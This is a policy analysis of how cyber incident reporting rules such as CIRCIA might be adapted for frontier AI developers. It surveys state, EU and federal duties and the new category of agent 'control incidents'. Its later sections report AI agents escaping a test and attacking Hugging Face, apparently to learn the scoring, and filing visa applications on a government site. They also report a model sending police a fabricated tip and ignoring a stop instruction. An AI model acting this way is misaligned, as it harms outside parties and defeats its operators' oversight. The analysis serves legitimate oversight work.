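# Applying the design of cyber incident reporting to frontier AI developers

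## How does mandatory cyber incident reporting work?

Mandatory cyber incident reporting is a legal duty on certain organisations to tell a government body about cybersecurity incidents within a fixed time. A cybersecurity incident is an event in which a computer system or its information is the target of harm or unauthorised access. For example, a thief might copy a customer database, or criminals might encrypt a hospital's records and demand money to unlock them. According to *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA proposed its own rule, more than three dozen federal reporting requirements were already in effect, and all 50 states had laws on reporting or disclosing at least some data breaches.

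Several governments now impose or propose similar duties on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each law defines these companies differently, often by computing power and revenue.

### The parts of a reporting rule

Mondaq's *PERSPECTIVE*, a commentary on the coming US rule, opens with an operator at a Midwestern water utility who notices a control system communicating with the outside world, which it should not do. Nobody yet knows whether the cause is a misconfigured device, a curious researcher or the start of an attack. Eight parts of the rule determine what the utility must do next.

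A utility that has a cyber incident first needs to know whether it is a covered entity, meaning an organisation that has a duty to report. Laws usually define covered entities by industry, size or some special danger, such as a stock of hazardous chemicals. The threshold is the test for whether an event must be reported. The trigger is the fact or state of knowledge that starts the clock, such as discovery or reasonable belief, and the deadline is how long the utility then has to report. The rule also sets what the report must contain and who receives it, which may be a security agency, a regulator or the people whose data leaked. Protections limit what others may do to the utility with the information it reports. Use covers what the recipient must or may do with the report.

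According to CISA, a rule's purpose shapes most of the other choices in its design. Rules that serve national or economic security tend to set shorter deadlines and almost always require organisations to report to a federal agency. Rules that protect privacy or consumers often require organisations to report to the affected individuals, and sometimes also to credit reporting agencies.

### The purposes of CIRCIA

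The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is a good model case because CISA explained its reasoning at length. Critical infrastructure means the systems a country cannot easily do without, such as power, water, hospitals and banking. CISA had historically relied on the companies that run these systems to cooperate voluntarily. According to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, the Act grew out of a worry that voluntary reporting left the government unaware of major attacks. Two that stood out were SolarWinds, in which intruders reached customers of a widely used software product by hiding malicious code in its legitimate updates, and the 2021 hack of Colonial Pipeline, a fuel carrier. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a few weeks before the Act became law on 15 March 2022, added urgency.

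Congress wrote no explicit statement of purpose into the Act, so CISA inferred one from the text and the debates around it. In CISA's reading, reports should protect national security, economic security, and public health and safety by letting the government help victims, detect attack campaigns and warn others. An agency that learns of an intrusion early can offer the victim staff and services. It can also compare reports and notice that two apparently unrelated break-ins, say at a hospital and a port, are the work of one group. It can then send the warning signs and countermeasures, without the victim's name, to organisations the group has not yet reached.

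Congress requires several of these steps. CISA must pass each report to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours, review incident reports immediately for warning signs that it can share, and publish anonymised findings every quarter. Law enforcement agencies may also use the reports to find and prosecute attackers.

CISA concluded that the system needs enough reports, submitted quickly. Many early commenters had warned that too many reports would bury the important ones. CISA conceded that returns diminish at some point, but thought that modern methods for handling large data sets could manage the volume, and said that it worried more about receiving too few reports. It cited Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, who told senators after SolarWinds that "the more dots you have, the more likely you are to see a pattern". But CISA acknowledged that every report costs somebody money,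 so it did not try to capture every incident that the Act would let it reach.

The Act requires a covered entity to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a reportable one has occurred, and to report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Early reports are often wrong or incomplete, so CISA uses supplemental reports, in which the entity adds or corrects facts as it learns them.

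### Who would report, and how often

CIRCIA applies to critical infrastructure, which federal policy divides into 16 sectors. They include energy, water, healthcare, finance, transport, communications, information technology, food and agriculture, chemicals and commercial premises. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), most companies operate in at least one of them. Congress left it to CISA to decide which organisations in these sectors must report.

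*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) summarises the 2024 proposal's test for covered entities. An organisation in one of the sectors is covered if it exceeds the federal size standards for a small business. A smaller one is also covered if it meets a criterion specific to its sector.

CISA estimated that 316,244 entities would fall under this test and would submit 210,525 reports between 2023 and 2033. It counted from the year it started spending on the programme, which was before anyone could have reported. If the rule had come out on time, in late 2025, eight full years of reporting would have remained. Spread evenly over those years, the total is about 26,000 reports a year, or 72 a day. That is about one report a year for every twelve covered entities. The number of separate incidents would be lower, since the total includes supplemental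 reports and reports of ransom payments.

The typical covered entity would go years without reporting anything. CISA estimated that the rule would cost $2.6 billion over the period, $1.4 billion for industry and $1.2 billion for the federal government. Industry's largest cost would be reading and understanding the rule, followed by preserving data and records, and then reporting itself. The total for industry would therefore depend much more on how many organisations the rule covers than on how many incidents they suffer.

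### What makes an incident "substantial"

Covered entities would have to report only "substantial" cyber incidents. CISA defines a cyber incident as an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system or the integrity, confidentiality or availability of the information on it. Information is confidential if only authorised people can see it, has integrity if nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it, and is available if its users can access it when they need it. An older federal definition also included events that "imminently" jeopardise a system, but Congress removed that word for CIRCIA.

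A cyber incident becomes substantial if it leads to any one of four results:

1. a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of the entity's information system or network;
2. a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operational systems and processes;
3. a disruption of its ability to do business, run industrial operations or deliver goods and services;
4. unauthorised access to its systems or nonpublic information through a compromised cloud provider, managed service provider or other data host, or through a compromise in the supply chain.

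The proposal sets no numerical thresholds for "substantial" or "serious". CISA gives examples instead, and says that the answer depends on the facts of each case. Ransomware that encrypts a core business system would normally count, and so would an intruder's persistent access to a network. A public website going down for a few minutes normally would not count, but it might if the company is a webmail provider and the website is its product. Under the safety test, a cyber incident that noticeably raises the chance of a chemical release would count, as would one that sends out false emergency alerts. If ransomware at a supplier of medical-records software leaves a hospital unable to operate, the hospital would have to report even though nobody attacked it directly, and the supplier may have to report as well.

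CISA treats access through a third party more strictly than other types of incident. It interprets the Act as covering business disruptions only above some minimum level of seriousness, although the relevant passage doesn't state one. It sets no minimum for break-ins through a supplier, because an attack like SolarWinds can do national damage while hurting each victim only slightly, so a company with a trivial intrusion may hold a piece of evidence about a very large attack.

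An incident must also have caused actual harm to be reportable. Blocked phishing emails, failed login attempts and stolen credentials cancelled before use would typically fall below the threshold. CISA notes that some other reporting rules cover imminent or potential harm, and it sees good reasons for either approach, but it interprets the Act as requiring actual harm. It may raise the threshold above the minimum that Congress set but may not lower it. The proposal also excludes lawful government operations, threats of disruption made for extortion, and intrusions carried out in good faith at the system owner's request, such as a commissioned security test.

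Ransom payments fall under a separate reporting duty with a lower threshold. According to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026), a covered entity would have to report a payment even when the ransomware attack behind it was not a substantial incident.

### A rule still waiting for publication

None of this is yet in force for private companies. CISA asked for written comments in September 2022 and received 131. That autumn it also held ten public sessions around the country and separate sessions for each sector. It published the proposed rule in the Federal Register on 4 April 2024, about three weeks after the Act's deadline. According to *CIRCIA*, a Congressional Research Service brief on the proposal, the final rule was due 18 months later, in October 2025.

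CISA missed that date, and the target moved to May 2026. Officials signalled changes to the process after what Matishak, in *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away*, calls an industry backlash. The agency decided to hold another round of town halls, but a lapse in funding for its parent department, Homeland Security, delayed them until June 2026. In July the government's regulatory agenda set a new target of September. CISA missed that target too, and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October.

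The objections changed little between 2022 and 2026. Many speakers at the town halls thought the rule was too broad and wanted CISA to drop the size test. This is a reasonable objection, since size is a weak indicator of danger. Fein and colleagues, lawyers at Covington & Burling, add that a covered entity would have to report a qualifying incident even if the affected systems had nothing to do with critical infrastructure. CISA did not promise to narrow the definition of a covered entity, but it repeatedly asked critics for objective criteria and specific wording.

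Others feared a flood of minor reports. The estimate of 72 reports a day seems manageable for a national agency with automated tools, but it assumes that companies report only what the definition covers. A company with 72 hours, incomplete information and a definition that depends on the word "substantial" may well decide that reporting is safer than arguing later about whether it should have. One commenter in 2022 had the opposite worry, that a narrow definition would leave CISA with an incomplete understanding of the threats.

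Duplication is probably the best-founded complaint. A hospital or a bank already reports to other regulators, and CIRCIA does not cancel those duties. The Act exempts an entity from reporting to CISA if it already has to give another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar timetable, and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. But the proposal did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). Fein and colleagues expected limited progress, judging by CISA's careful phrasing at the town halls.

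It is not known whether CISA changed any of this, because the draft final rule was not public when the law firm Wiley published *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (October 2026). The rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and there was no sign of a published version by early December. National Law Review expects it to take effect in early 2027. Federal civilian agencies already have to report cyber incidents under other federal requirements, MeriTalk notes, and CISA encourages other organisations to report voluntarily. CISA released a more detailed reporting form on 9 November. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the form adds detail from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods, so analysts can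 compare reports.

Congress passed CIRCIA more than four years ago, but no organization has yet had to file a report under it. CISA's figures for reporting volume and cost, and the benefits it describes, are all forecasts.

### Five assumptions behind the design

CIRCIA's design makes sense under certain conditions. Later sections examine whether the five relevant here hold for frontier AI developers.

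Mandatory cyber incident reporting covers many companies. CISA needs many reports to tell a campaign from an isolated break-in and to draw conclusions that hold beyond a few cases. Having many reporting companies also helps protect each one's identity. CISA has to remove the victim's identity before it shares a report with other companies or the public, and that is easier when the report could have come from any of several thousand utilities.

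The company reporting a cyber incident is its victim. Several commenters urged CISA to remember this when it enforces the rule, and to prefer collaboration to punishment. The Act's legal protections are also consistent with the idea that the law should not make a company that has suffered a loss worse off for reporting it.

Mandatory cyber incident reporting is designed mainly for attacks by outsiders. CISA's proposed definition is wider, since it covers incidents "regardless of cause", and an employee who gets into systems without permission can cause a reportable incident. But the purposes of reporting are to track adversaries' methods, disrupt foreign governments and criminal groups, and prosecute offenders, all of which apply only when there is a hostile actor.

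When an operator at the water utility sees something odd, her colleagues can investigate before the utility has to report anything to CISA. Once they have good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, the utility has 72 hours to report it.

Writing a report takes staff time from a company in the middle of an emergency, so requiring one is justified only if the recipient can do something useful with it. CISA can help because it can see incidents across all 16 sectors, it can call on other federal agencies, and a fix that worked for one victim will often work for the next organisation that runs the same software.

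## Which reporting duties already apply to frontier AI developers?

A frontier AI developer that has a serious incident today may already have to report it to a government, although nobody has yet had to file a report under CIRCIA. The European Union's duty for the largest models has applied since August 2025. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The US federal government has no binding rule, but throughout the autumn of 2026 it told developers to report anyway.

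| Instrument | Who is covered | Who receives reports | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | California Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers, on lines similar to California's | An office within the state's Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Enacted, takes effect in January 2027 |
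| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers, on lines similar to California's | State authorities | Civil penalties | Enacted, annual independent audits begin in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Applies since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
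| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | Set by each member state | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that choose to sign | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None of its own | Published in July 2025, voluntary |

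### The state laws and the EU Act

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. All such companies must report critical safety incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for failing to do so.

The fines are small for the companies that would pay them. The EU's maximum under Article 55 is 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. California could fine the same company $1 million per violation. A company that size is more likely to comply with SB 53 out of fear of publicity than fear of the fine.

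SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their plans for managing severe risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. Incident reports are part of that check. Because the law is new, California still has to settle basic matters, such as how officials should sort the reports they receive. *Trust but Verify* says the state also needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

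On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations to expand incident reporting and to let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These proposals don't change what a developer must report now.

New York and Illinois both built on California's law. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, writes in the summary *United States* that Illinois went further by adding annual independent audits, while Connecticut chose a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

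All of these laws leave out most of the companies that build or run AI agents. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's new rules, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that open models and AI agents also urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices. Such an incident could happen without any frontier developer's involvement, and a law that covers only frontier developers would then require nobody to report it. This is a gap, but a duty on everyone who runs an agent would be as broad and as costly to industry as CIRCIA.

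The EU AI Act has two separate reporting duties. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so the EU duty covers more models. Article 73 applies to AI systems used for purposes the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. It would apply to a frontier developer only if the developer supplied such a system itself. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending package postponing the high-risk duties had entered into force that month.

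The Code of Practice explains in more detail how to meet Article 55. Signing is optional, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show compliance. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out, but a company that doesn't sign still has to report under Article 55.

On paper the EU has the strongest regime, since it combines a binding duty, a single main recipient and large fines. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the duty has key limitations, and that incidents like the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act with its purpose firmly in mind. One difficulty is that the Act's duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, and a model in internal testing may not have been placed there yet. LawAI also points to a May incident at RubyGems, a software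 package service, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal, both of which came to light only later.

### A federal instruction without a federal rule

In September 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no federal law that generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour. It reported that a company that discovers something alarming in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly unless it involves a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or an industry-specific rule. The position was the same two months later, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*.

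Several bills would change this. The most direct is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on 25 June (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Under the bill, the Department of Commerce would decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and their developers would report to it. Moran's announcement, reproduced in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, lists theft of model weights and attempts by a model to resist shutdown among the reportable events. Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious events.

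The bill borrows some of CIRCIA's design. A developer could file an initial report in good faith and supplement it later, and Commerce could share reports with law enforcement and the intelligence agencies. Unlike CIRCIA, the bill bases coverage on what a model can do, not on the company's size or industry. That is a better test for AI, where one product can create most of the danger, but it depends on Commerce assessing new models quickly enough to designate them before an incident occurs. The announcement doesn't mention a penalty for failing to report.

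The bill has stalled, according to Delo. A rival, the FRONTIER Act, would require companies training frontier models to report safety incidents and submit to outside review. It was part of a bipartisan draft that its sponsors split into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September one of the sponsors, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought the package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Tam later wrote that the federal proposals had not yet become law.

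Anthropic has also drafted a bill and shared it with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, and outside evaluators to report certain imminent risks. Requiring evaluators to report is a useful idea because it would give the department a source other than the developer. But the draft comes from a company it would regulate, and it would also override some state laws on incident reporting.

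While these bills were pending, President Trump sought faster action by setting up the Super Intelligence Force in late September. This task force of senior officials is chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, its first action followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model under test had submitted visa applications. The model had filed 20 incomplete applications on a live State Department website between May and August. None were processed, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

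The Force responded that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Its leaders added that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The statement is not a rule, though it is worded like one. The Force is not a regulator, and the statement does not specify what counts as an incident, who must report or what happens to a company that fails to report. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

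A developer would still be unwise to ignore it. One of the Force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies that mislead the public about the safety of their products. The government can also put pressure on a company as a buyer of AI and in other ways. Such pressure may lead a company to report a problem it knows about, but it does little to help the company decide whether a doubtful event is worth reporting.

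At that first meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted its charter and started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The period ends in mid-February 2027. The Force also asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (in which a user talks a model out of its restrictions) and other incidents.

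The next day NIST (which sets technical standards), the National Security Agency and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The practices include channels for reporting to all three agencies. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the practices as voluntary.

On 12 November Michael told the Force that he was making progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. There was no public sign of a finished standard by early December.

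The same November meeting produced a recommendation that agencies relax enforcement over some cyber incidents, but accounts differ on who would benefit. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the aim was to encourage AI companies to report, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. Geller's account is probably more accurate, because it quotes the Force on organisations that recently had "reasonable protections in place", which describes victims. CNA also reports that the Force discussed how to get critical infrastructure companies to come forward. If Geller is right, the relief would not help a developer whose own model caused the incident.

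The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September, also does not require them to notify regulators and sets no reporting deadlines, according to Delo. On 3 December the companies and the White House agreed dates for hiring external auditors, holding board reviews and setting internal controls. The milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* do not include incident reporting.

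Disclosure to the federal government still depends mainly on the companies, and their record is mixed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and other firms disclosed a series of other incidents, often weeks or months late. CNA reports that in some cases they did so only after independent researchers had found the incidents.

### Do ordinary cyber rules reach AI companies?

AI companies are also software companies that hold valuable data, so laws written without AI in mind may apply to them.

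CIRCIA will very likely apply to frontier AI developers once its final rule takes effect. They belong to the information technology sector, and every well-known one easily exceeds the size threshold in CISA's proposed rule, which for software companies is a few tens of millions of dollars in annual revenue. Even if CISA drops that threshold, the proposal also covers companies that supply information technology to the federal government, so a developer with federal customers would probably remain covered.

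Theft of model weights is the clearest case of an incident that is reportable without a special AI law. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Because weights are stored as computer files, an intruder who copies them causes a serious loss of confidentiality, which CIRCIA's definition of a substantial incident covers.

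CIRCIA may cover the theft of model weights better than the AI laws do. SB 53 counts such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, while Moran's bill would make the theft itself reportable. Until either CIRCIA's rule or a bill like Moran's takes effect, a developer could have the weights of its best model stolen and have no clear duty to tell the US government.

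The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, also requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident publicly within days of deciding that it is material to investors, as Merken and Scarcella explain. Google's parent company and Meta are listed. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, Anthropic filed for a listing in October, and its shares were due to start trading in mid-November.

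The SEC rule is a poor substitute for safety reporting. Its definition of a cybersecurity incident concerns harm to the company's own systems and information, so it fits stolen weights much better than an agent that damages somebody else's systems. It also lets the company decide whether an incident is material, meaning important to investors. A developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue might reasonably conclude that 20 stray visa applications are not material, although a safety regulator would want to know about them.

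State data breach laws apply to AI developers as they do to everyone else, but only when personal information leaks. They don't cover cases where a model behaves very badly without leaking any.

Together, these rules cover a developer reasonably well when someone attacks it, but much less well when its model is the attacker. In the July incident, an outsider had entered Hugging Face's systems, so under CIRCIA's proposed rule any duty to report would most naturally have fallen on Hugging Face, not OpenAI.

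### Is AI law repeating the overlap in cyber law?

CIRCIA also created a council of federal agencies to deal with overlapping cyber rules. In *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government* (2023), the Cyber Incident Reporting Council counted 52 federal reporting requirements, with 45 in effect across 22 agencies and seven proposed. The Council suggested a model definition of a reportable incident, a model deadline and a common form, and asked agencies to consider a single place to file.

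Agencies have found this hard to put into practice, and CISA's own 2024 proposal left the duplication largely in place. By then, each agency had its own statute, purposes and forms. Later that year, *Securing America's Digital Future*, a set of recommendations for the next administration by Cilluffo, Montgomery and colleagues, still called for a comprehensive review of cyber laws and regulations to find gaps, inconsistencies and outdated definitions. Agreeing on a common definition before the rules existed would have been much easier.

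Large AI developers face only a handful of AI reporting duties so far, and the state laws derive from a common source. But three states have legislated since September 2025, and California and New York already set different deadlines. There is no binding federal rule, and current practices and proposals involve different agencies. The October practices point developers to NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, while Michael is designing another process from the Department of War. Moran and Anthropic both want reports to go to Commerce, whose AI testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, according to Delo, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.

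Duplicate paperwork is a weaker objection for frontier developers than for hospitals or small water utilities. Frontier developers have lawyers and money, and sending similar reports to four governments costs them little compared with training a model. The greater danger is that no government will have a full picture. CISA expects tens of thousands of reports a year and could tolerate missing some. Frontier developers may produce only a few serious ones, and California, New York, Illinois and the EU could each receive a different selection under a different definition.

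Sharing reports between governments could help, but the channels for doing so are limited. LawAI notes that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows EU regulators to pass information to their American counterparts. That requires a confidentiality arrangement with a regulatory authority, and it is not obvious which US body would qualify. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Delo points out that neither government can send information it doesn't get from its own companies.

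California's SB 53 provides for a possible federal reporting scheme. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, even if it doesn't require reports to California. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated standard, California treats it as complying with the state's reporting duty. A developer that then fails to meet the federal standard breaks California law.

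This is more generous than CIRCIA's exemption, which depends on a sharing agreement. Because a guidance document can qualify, California could designate even a voluntary federal standard, perhaps the one that Michael is writing, and it would become binding on any developer that chose to rely on it. But California might then no longer learn of incidents at companies based in the state, unless the federal government agreed to pass the reports on.

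For now there is nothing to designate, and California's decision would not settle what a developer must report to New York or Illinois. Some in Congress prefer to override the states. According to Saxena, the office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft behind the FRONTIER Act, said that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of all three states. A single federal duty would be simpler and would put all the reports in one place. But the state laws impose the only binding AI reporting duties in the United States, so if Congress overrode them before a federal system was ready to receive reports, developers would for a time have no AI-specific duty to report to anyone in the country.

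## What changes when the incident is something the model did?

Lawmakers wrote cyber reporting rules for victims, so the rules fit poorly when a developer's own model causes the incident. On 16 October 2026, the three US agencies behind the ten practices for AI agents (NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA) defined this kind of event separately, as a control incident. National Law Review explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

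An intruder who copies a developer's files causes a cybersecurity incident. If the developer's AI agent sends money to a stranger when nobody told it to, that is a control incident, even if every computer involved worked as designed.

### The October definitions

The agencies' full term is "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which a recent executive order tells federal bodies to use instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

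The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by their operator, the organisation running them. These limits can be explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to define the agents' task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

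Unlike CIRCIA, this definition does not require harm. A control incident occurs when an agent breaks its operator's limits in a significant way, even if nobody outside the company notices. It need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contacting outside parties, making unauthorised payments, and exploiting a weakness created by someone's mistake. The last example means that a developer's own error does not exclude an event from the category.

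A drawback of the definition is that the operator sets the limits that count. A developer that gives its agents very broad permissions could have fewer control incidents than a cautious competitor whose agents do the same things under tighter rules. The word "implicit" helps, since no operator should need a written rule against lying to the police. But it also means the developer may have to decide after the event what it had meant to forbid.

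NIST had tried a wider category in slides for a workshop on 14 May. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed dividing incidents into attacks on AI systems, where AI is the object, and "AI-induced incidents", where AI is the subject. The second group covered harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, with examples ranging from criminals using a model to help build a biological weapon to a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions.

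The October category is much narrower, since it covers only what agents do without being told to. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA said the guidance was particularly for unreleased, cutting-edge agents with reduced safeguards and for other high-risk systems that the public cannot use. The category therefore excludes most of the harm that people experience from AI products.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

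The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, best shows the difference between target and source. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (both August 2026) cover most of the sequence of events.

- 11 to 13 July: agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test entered Hugging Face's systems.
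- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- 20 July: OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed publicly that its models had left their test environment, a date recorded in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).
- 26 August: OpenAI published its technical report, on the same day as reports by METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups.

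Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, although OpenAI had not told them to. Hugging Face could examine the traces the agents left on its systems, while OpenAI had records of what the agents had done and written. Only OpenAI's records could support a finding about why the agents did it, such as METR's conclusion that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

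Suppose a rule like CIRCIA had been in force and Hugging Face had sent CISA a prompt, accurate report on 16 July. The company could have described an intrusion, but not what the agents had been assigned to do or why they behaved as they did. CISA would probably have looked for a hostile group and warned that group's other likely targets, because its system is built to do that.

A report from OpenAI would have been useful for a different reason, which is that an agent's operator can often stop it, whereas the victim of a cyberattack usually cannot stop the attacker. Once OpenAI knew that the agents were its own, it could act on them directly, protecting any other organisation they might reach. Identifying the operator quickly is therefore more useful in a control incident than in most cyberattacks, where the attacker may turn out to be a group in a country that will not arrest its members.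 This advantage disappears if an agent has copied its model elsewhere, and the October practices single out the copying of model weights as a channel to watch closely.

The agencies recommend steps that would bring the two sets of evidence together. Developers should maintain channels for outsiders to report problems. They should also notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised, including organisations that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with those organisations' investigators.

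That partly answers a complaint in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga. He objects that the document is addressed to organisations that train or test agents, although none of the victims he lists was doing either when it was affected. He is right about the main audience. Still, a victim probably gains more from a prompt call from the developer than from its own copy of the guidance, provided the developer knows that the incident has happened.

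He also counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent behaviour that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and thinks the true number is probably above 80. About half reached an outside party. The count is one vendor's tally, but if it is roughly right, a rule that relies on victims to report would miss the other half of the disclosed cases, which had no outside victim.

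### Twenty visa applications

Hugging Face suffered an intrusion, so at least part of that event fits the cyber definition, but Anthropic's visa applications don't fit it at all.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described four kinds of unintended behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. The company withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request. According to 24h's *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, a Vietnamese account of the Washington Post's reporting, the State Department then said that a model had submitted the 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, through a public form on the department's website, and had not compromised any of its systems.

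Press accounts differ on the year of the applications. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them all to 2026, with the single application first. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the group of 19 to August 2025. The White House said that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September, so the 19 applications went unnoticed for either a few weeks or more than a year.

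The submission was a control incident because the model acted outside the task Anthropic had given it. Nobody broke into anything, the website stayed up, and the model saw no private information and altered no one else's records. If a tourist had submitted the same incomplete form, it would have been an ordinary mistake. The State Department could not tell from the form what Anthropic had intended, and a model's incomplete application may look much like a person's.

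In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew something was wrong and said so first. Here the affected agency might never have found out, so only the developer could realistically have reported the incident.

A second form shows why the definition needs the word "implicit". On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent Philadelphia's police a tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to remember someone in the area who matched a description. It had made this up. The website's spam filter stopped the tip before any detective saw it.

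According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), the instructions for the model that submitted the tip did not prohibit submitting forms. The tip therefore broke only an implicit limit. In another of Anthropic's cases, a model broke an explicit limit by submitting a form after an instruction to stop. Both submissions fall within the definition if they were significant.

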